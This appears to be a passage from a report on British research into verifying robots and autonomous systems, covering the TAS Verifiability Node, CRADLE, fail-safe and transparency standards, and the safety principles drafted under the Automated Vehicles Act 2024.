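The Verifiability Node was meant to give combined verification a firmer mathematical basis. Aarhus University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability* gives its length as 42 months. Fisher and Ana Cavalcanti of York were Mousavi's deputies.

The Node's researchers thought that a single modelling language or verification tool for all autonomous systems was neither feasible nor desirable. A robot may contain hand-written rules, learned components and motors, and different people build and check each. They therefore tried to relate the mathematical meanings of different languages, so that a proof about one part and a test of another could support the same conclusion.

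About halfway through the project, Mousavi and colleagues reported that they had designed a first generation of languages for stating properties and operational requirements, and had built part of the common mathematical framework in a theorem prover. They had also combined several models of a robot arm that helps people dress, and developed an algorithm for spotting anomalies at runtime. They counted the road-junction study among the Node's results, although Alves, Dennis and Fisher had already published earlier stages of it.

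The TAS Verifiability Node also offered four free tools. RoboTool lets engineers model robots graphically, and HyConf tests whether a physical system behaves as its model predicts. MCAPL is the framework behind the junction program, and ROSMonitoring checks robots while they run. Some of this software probably came with the researchers, since ROSMonitoring's online repository still has Liverpool's initials in its name.

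The most ambitious part of the plan was a "verified autonomy store", modelled on app stores. A developer might submit an obstacle-avoidance module for drones, and the store would verify it and check it again after each update. Customers would get the software with its models, the evidence, and a statement of which machines and environments it suited. This statement is essential because a module verified for calm air may be useless in a gale. If it worked, the store could save developers from repeating expensive checks.

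The Node's researchers presented the store as part of their vision for about ten years ahead, well beyond the end of their grant. The tools they released help engineers check their own systems, whereas the store would have supplied systems that somebody had already checked. The researchers also still had to finish formalising their newer languages and extend their method for checking agents to a wider range of components.

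Researchers also worked with a real firefighting drone, which uses thermal and depth cameras to look for a fire on the wall of a building, then flies close and sprays it. They modelled its software and hardware, generated simulations and tests from the models, and compared the drone's behaviour with what they expected. In 2026, Farrell and colleagues still listed uncertain perception, assuring sensing that uses machine learning, and getting permission to fly among the drone's open problems.

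They also consider the assurance of autonomous systems in general unresolved. Some of the problems need new research, while for others academics already have techniques that few engineers use. The report's four organisers come from the network's four universities, so this is a fairly candid assessment by insiders.

### CRADLE

Fisher is now the academic director of CRADLE, the Centre for Robotic Autonomy in Demanding and Long-lasting Environments, at Manchester. Its industrial partner is the engineering company Jacobs, now Amentum. The university, the company and EPSRC agreed to provide £8.75 million over five years, according to *The University of Manchester launches new robotics research centre* (Marsh, 2023). Contributions in kind bring the total to £10 million. The university also planned to support 12 PhD students. The project runs from September 2023 to August 2028.

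Jacobs provided $4.6 million of CRADLE's $11 million in funding, or about two-fifths, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK funding for international robotics research centre*. ORCA Hub had expected about half its budget to come from industry, spread over many partners. Having one main company gives CRADLE's research a more obvious route into practical use, but the research may also follow that company's needs more closely.

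Dennis is the academic lead for assurance, one of CRADLE's five themes. The others are components, software architecture, interaction between people and robots, and demonstrations. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot that photographs a room containing radioactive material. An ordinary control system drives the robot. A separate agent, which the researchers formally verify, monitors whether the robot is keeping to its safety rules and takes corrective action if it isn't.

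The design adapts the older idea of isolating decisions. The safety agent only has to detect a violation and respond, not plan the inspection, so it can probably stay small enough to verify thoroughly. Farrell and colleagues add that the control and safety systems must be physically separate and independent. If their sensors are separate too, both systems are less likely to miss the same hazard.

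Another of CRADLE's cases resembles ORCA Hub's work. Two underwater robots inspect the piles that hold up a pier, a job divers do now. They photograph each pile, squeeze it with a gripper at different heights to test its condition, and surface if the battery runs low or a fault occurs. The firefighting drone is also a CRADLE case, so at least one of the Verifiability Node's test problems carried over.

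CRADLE's link with ORCA Hub is looser. When Manchester announced CRADLE, it cited its own nuclear inspection robot and a folding drone for mine workings as earlier work, but did not mention ORCA Hub. Fisher was involved in both, and both address the same type of problem, but this does not show that the hub shaped CRADLE.

### Keeping robotics apart from AI

In *Insulating Robotics from an AI Winter*, Fisher (2025) argues that governments and investors have promised too much for AI. If confidence collapses, an "AI winter" of reduced funding and interest could extend to robotics, because people increasingly treat it as a branch of AI.

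Fisher wants the government to state that the two fields are linked but distinct. Much of a robot's software, such as adaptive control, fault diagnosis and working out where the robot is, need not involve AI. Where a robot does use AI, he would give the critical decisions to *symbolic* components, which follow explicit rules that engineers can verify, rather than to systems that learn from data. He also recommends a plan for retraining AI specialists and reusing their hardware after a crash, and wants private companies to adopt responsible-innovation guidance like the public sector's.

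The technical part of the case is stronger. Any claim that a learned system is correct is probabilistic, and the probability usually depends on data whose distribution nobody knows. That is a good reason not to let such a system decide alone how close a robot goes to a turbine. Fisher also thought AI's practical uses looked limited to recognising and generating patterns, which is no longer true. His case for verification doesn't depend on that view, because even a very capable system is hard to certify if nobody can say how often it will fail.

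Separating the fields may be harder than Fisher suggests. One of the underwater vehicles that Farrell and colleagues discuss uses neural networks to interpret sonar, and a symbolic decision-maker on such a vehicle would depend on the networks' output. Farrell and colleagues also note that learned systems usually scale better than symbolic ones but are harder to verify.

Fisher has an interest in this advice, because his own field would gain from separate treatment. But he also warns that if "physical AI" replaces robotics as a subject, robotics could suffer while enthusiasm for AI continues. Responsible AI UK's shift away from robots during the AI boom gives that worry some support.

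## Standards, regulators and the law on self-driving vehicles

Research on assurance can change practice through technical standards, researchers who advise the government, and laws that prevent the use of unassured machines. The verification researchers have clearly contributed to standards, and Michael Fisher works part-time in government. However, the most developed British law on autonomous systems, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, does not seem to have come from their work.

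### Standards for safe failure and transparency

Many machines can fail safely by stopping, but a drone that stops its motors falls. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work. If a drone loses its signal, it must retrace its path and land by itself. A collision on the way could, in the worst case, start a fire or an explosion. The project team analysed the hazards, derived safety requirements from them and looked for faults that could disable several safeguards at once. They also used laboratory experiments and a simulated mine with obstacles, including people.

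IEEE, an international professional body for engineers, published a general standard on this problem, IEEE 7009-2024, in July 2024. IEEE (2024) describes it as a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. According to StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, developers can also use it to grade how safely a system fails, from weakly to strongly, to have that grade tested and certified, and to learn how to improve a system that does badly.

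Wallace, the chair of the working group, describes the standard as a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an introduction to the standard's evidence base. For ORCA Hub's underwater vehicle at Blyth, a developer might list faults such as a lost link or a blocked sonar, specify a safe response to each, and test that the vehicle still responds safely when its main computer has failed.

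According to Mousavi and colleagues, the TAS programme's Verifiability Node helped to design this standard and IEEE 7001, on transparency. Three of the verification researchers also joined Wallace and others in writing a paper on the fail-safe standard while it was still a draft. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022) discusses one example from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one.

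This is good evidence of a contribution, but the Node did not start either standard. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) dates the transparency project to 2016 and the fail-safe project to 2017, and the Node began in November 2020. IEEE approved the fail-safe project in June 2017, four months before ORCA Hub began. The evidence base also does not show which research shaped the standard. It lists 505 publications, and Wallace warns that a listed publication did not necessarily influence the result.

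The transparency standard defines testable levels for five groups of stakeholders, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* explains. Each group has its own levels because a passenger, for example, has different needs from an accident investigator. Developers can use the levels to assess an existing system or set requirements for a new one.

An IEEE standard is binding only if a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, mentions neither standard, although it discusses how vehicles should handle faults and whether they should be able to explain their behaviour.

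### Advice inside government

Fisher, a verification specialist, spends two days a week on secondment to what he calls the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, where he advises on robotics and autonomous systems. He also works on fail-safe design with the British Standards Institution, the national standards body.

Fisher doesn't name any policy that came out of this advice. His secondment is weak evidence of influence on the rules for self-driving vehicles, because the Department for Transport, not his host department, is responsible for those rules.

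### How the Automated Vehicles Act works

The government says the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 builds on a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law. They published their joint report in January 2022, and the Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024. No source seems to trace the Act to ORCA Hub.

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in Leeds, for example, first needs *type approval*, in which an approval authority checks that the vehicle model meets technical, safety and environmental standards. A new United Nations regulation on automated driving would add checks on the company itself. The company would have to run a safety management system, monitor its vehicles in service, and submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. Assessors would also examine how it had tested the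 vehicle. The government expects the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

The vehicle then needs *authorisation*. The transport secretary must decide whether it passes the Act's "self-driving test". The test requires that the company has designed or adapted the vehicle with a feature that lets it travel autonomously, and that the vehicle can do so safely and legally. In judging safety, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a published statement of safety principles. The statement does not cover the moment when a car hands control back to a person, which the government plans to regulate separately.

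*Monitoring in use* begins once the taxis are running. Regulators can demand safety data and impose sanctions, and independent investigators can examine incidents. The transport secretary must report each year on how the whole self-driving fleet performs, including how well it follows the principles. The regulated company remains responsible for ensuring that its vehicles still meet the standard of the self-driving test.

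Much of this system is unfinished. The government published the draft principles on 17 June 2026 and closed the consultation on 9 September, but it does not appear to have published its response by early December. It plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to the ministerial statement *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026). The law firm CMS expects the full system to be in place in the second half of that year.

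Companies can already run trials and can apply for permits to run passenger services before then. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Answer 65 driverless car questions before industry takes shape* reported on 9 November 2026 that Londoners could use Uber to book rides in a small fleet of self-driving Wayve vehicles, with a licensed driver on board. Waymo and Baidu were preparing their own services.

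### How safe is a "careful and competent" driver?

Under the Act, the principles must be designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The draft sets the standard at the level of such drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one.

The Law Commissions consulted on three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The Commissions therefore left the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed.

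Some respondents to a 2025 call for evidence thought this standard was too low. They argued that it is not demanding even for people, that machines could do better, and that a modest target might put the public off. The government cites a survey by DG Cities, an urban innovation consultancy, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

The government replies that careful and competent drivers are already better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. It adds that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure. A higher standard would also go beyond the UN regulation, so developers might launch later in Britain, delaying any reduction in deaths and injuries.

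The argument about delay depends on the vehicles being safer than the drivers they replace. The UK Government relies mainly on research by Waymo, which reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles in the United States with nobody at the wheel. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Both findings concern only Waymo, and the insurance study used data the company supplied.

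The critics can also use them to argue that a standard based on careful drivers might require less than the technology can deliver, if one company's cars already have 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Whether it does depends on how often careful and competent drivers crash, and the government gives no figure for that.

American results may not hold in London either. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was "unconvinced" that they would carry over to the city's complex roads. Witnesses described cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres, and awkward encounters with emergency services. San Francisco's former transport director also questioned the operators' safety claims. The committee can only make recommendations, but Transport for London, the city's transport authority, could act on them, because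 the government needs its consent to issue a permit for a self-driving passenger service in London.

### Ten principles and few numbers

The draft turns the standard into ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times, including when something unexpected happens;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
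5. behave predictably and signal its intentions;
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group;
7. interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk in a collision;
8. respond safely to emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design; and
10. suit the place where it operates.

The sixth principle addresses a weakness of averages, since a fleet could reduce total injuries while injuring more cyclists. The tenth partly answers the London committee. A company that compares its vehicle with human drivers must use similar places and circumstances, and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so American crash figures alone should not be enough.

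Most of the principles are still broad. The first principle includes Rule 163 of the Highway Code, which doesn't specify how far ahead an overtaking car must be before it moves back in. The draft also doesn't rank the principles. A car that enters a bus lane to let an ambulance past may help the emergency services but break a traffic rule, so its engineers have to decide in advance which matters more.

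Several groups have complained about vagueness. Cycling UK's *Self-driving vehicles*, a response to the previous government's proposal, objected that the words "competent and careful" already appear in the legal definitions of careless and dangerous driving, where the charity considers them "hugely problematic". *Autonomous Vehicles*, the motorcycle trade body MCIA's response to the 2025 call for evidence, asked for clear, enforceable technical requirements because self-driving systems still struggle to detect motorcycles consistently. ITS UK, an association of transport technology companies, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but wants clearer definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

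The government prefers to define careful driving by behaviour because most people already describe it that way. In six public workshops, participants found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous but could easily list what such a driver does. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle approval authority to adapt its examiners' framework to self-driving vehicles. Officials will use the framework first for pilot services and probably later for authorisation. The Dutch authority is considering a similar approach, in which the benchmark is a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

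The government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argued that early fleets would be too small to produce enough data, that risk varies between roads, and that some police forces' collision records are unreliable. Crash figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

The argument about data is sound. If careful drivers have one serious crash every *N* miles, a fleet has to drive about 3*N* miles without one before anyone can conclude, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no worse. Suppose *N* is 10 million. Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would take more than 16 years to cover 30 million miles. A single serious crash would raise the requirement to about 47 million. The company would probably also have replaced the software many times by then.

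But a test of behaviour has this problem too. The UK Government assumes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This is reasonable for people, because an examiner who sees a learner handle several junctions well can rely on the learner's eyesight and common sense at the next one. A computer might pass the same test and then fail to recognise a person carrying a large mirror. The government accepts that self-driving vehicles may bring different risks from human drivers, but monitoring could reveal those risks only once the vehicles are on the road.

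### Tests of behaviour and proofs about decisions

An examiner can assess the whole vehicle, including its cameras, software and brakes, even if the car learned to drive from data and nobody can write down its rules. However, the test covers only the situations that arise, and the car may behave well in them for the wrong reason. For example, it might wait at a junction only because the car ahead has not moved, rather than because it has seen a pedestrian.

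Formal verification can check the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. It covers every situation in the model but cannot show that the car's beliefs are correct, as Alves, Dennis and Fisher's simulated junction illustrates. It also needs a decision-making program with explicit rules, which some self-driving cars may not have.

The draft principles deal mainly with how vehicles behave. The government decided that explainability did not need its own principle and belonged elsewhere in the regulatory system. This is defensible for authorisation, since being able to explain a car's mistakes does not make it safe. But leaving explainability out of accident investigations would be a serious gap. Farrell and colleagues point out that explanations help investigators trace faults and courts decide who is liable.

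A safety case could use both kinds of evidence. For the junction, its main claim might be that the car is as safe as a careful and competent driver within stated conditions. Engineers could support that claim with four narrower ones:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car never decides to pull out while it believes somebody is crossing | Model checking of the decision-making program | The belief may be wrong |
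| The car detects people who are crossing | Track tests, road tests and simulation | Unusual light, weather or clothing |
| The car carries out a decision to wait | Tests of the brakes and controls | Worn or faulty parts |
| The car stays within the conditions that the tests covered | A runtime monitor, then data from the fleet | The monitor may miss a change |

The last claim matters because the other evidence may not apply outside those conditions. It also corresponds to the draft's ninth principle, that a vehicle should recognise its limits and have a plan if it may exceed them. Such a plan is part of fail-safe design, so IEEE 7009 could be useful, although the government doesn't cite it.

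Developers already have voluntary guidance on building such an argument. The UL 4600 standard covers safety cases for fully automated vehicles. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at York have updated, applies to autonomous systems generally.

Farrell and colleagues regard it as an open question how to combine results from different methods into one defensible argument, and whether anybody can quantify the overall confidence. The methods may not even check the same property. In the model, "crossing" might mean that a person occupies a particular square of a grid, while on the test track it might mean that a dummy has moved a metre from the kerb. A person standing with one foot in the road could meet neither definition, so neither the proof nor the track test would cover them.

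The UN regulation would make a safety case compulsory at type approval, so companies will probably have to deal with this problem whatever the final principles contain. For authorisation, the government mentions evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads but not formal proof, although its wording leaves room for other evidence. It still has to consult on the details of authorisation and could use that consultation to settle what counts as adequate evidence for each principle, as ITS UK has asked.
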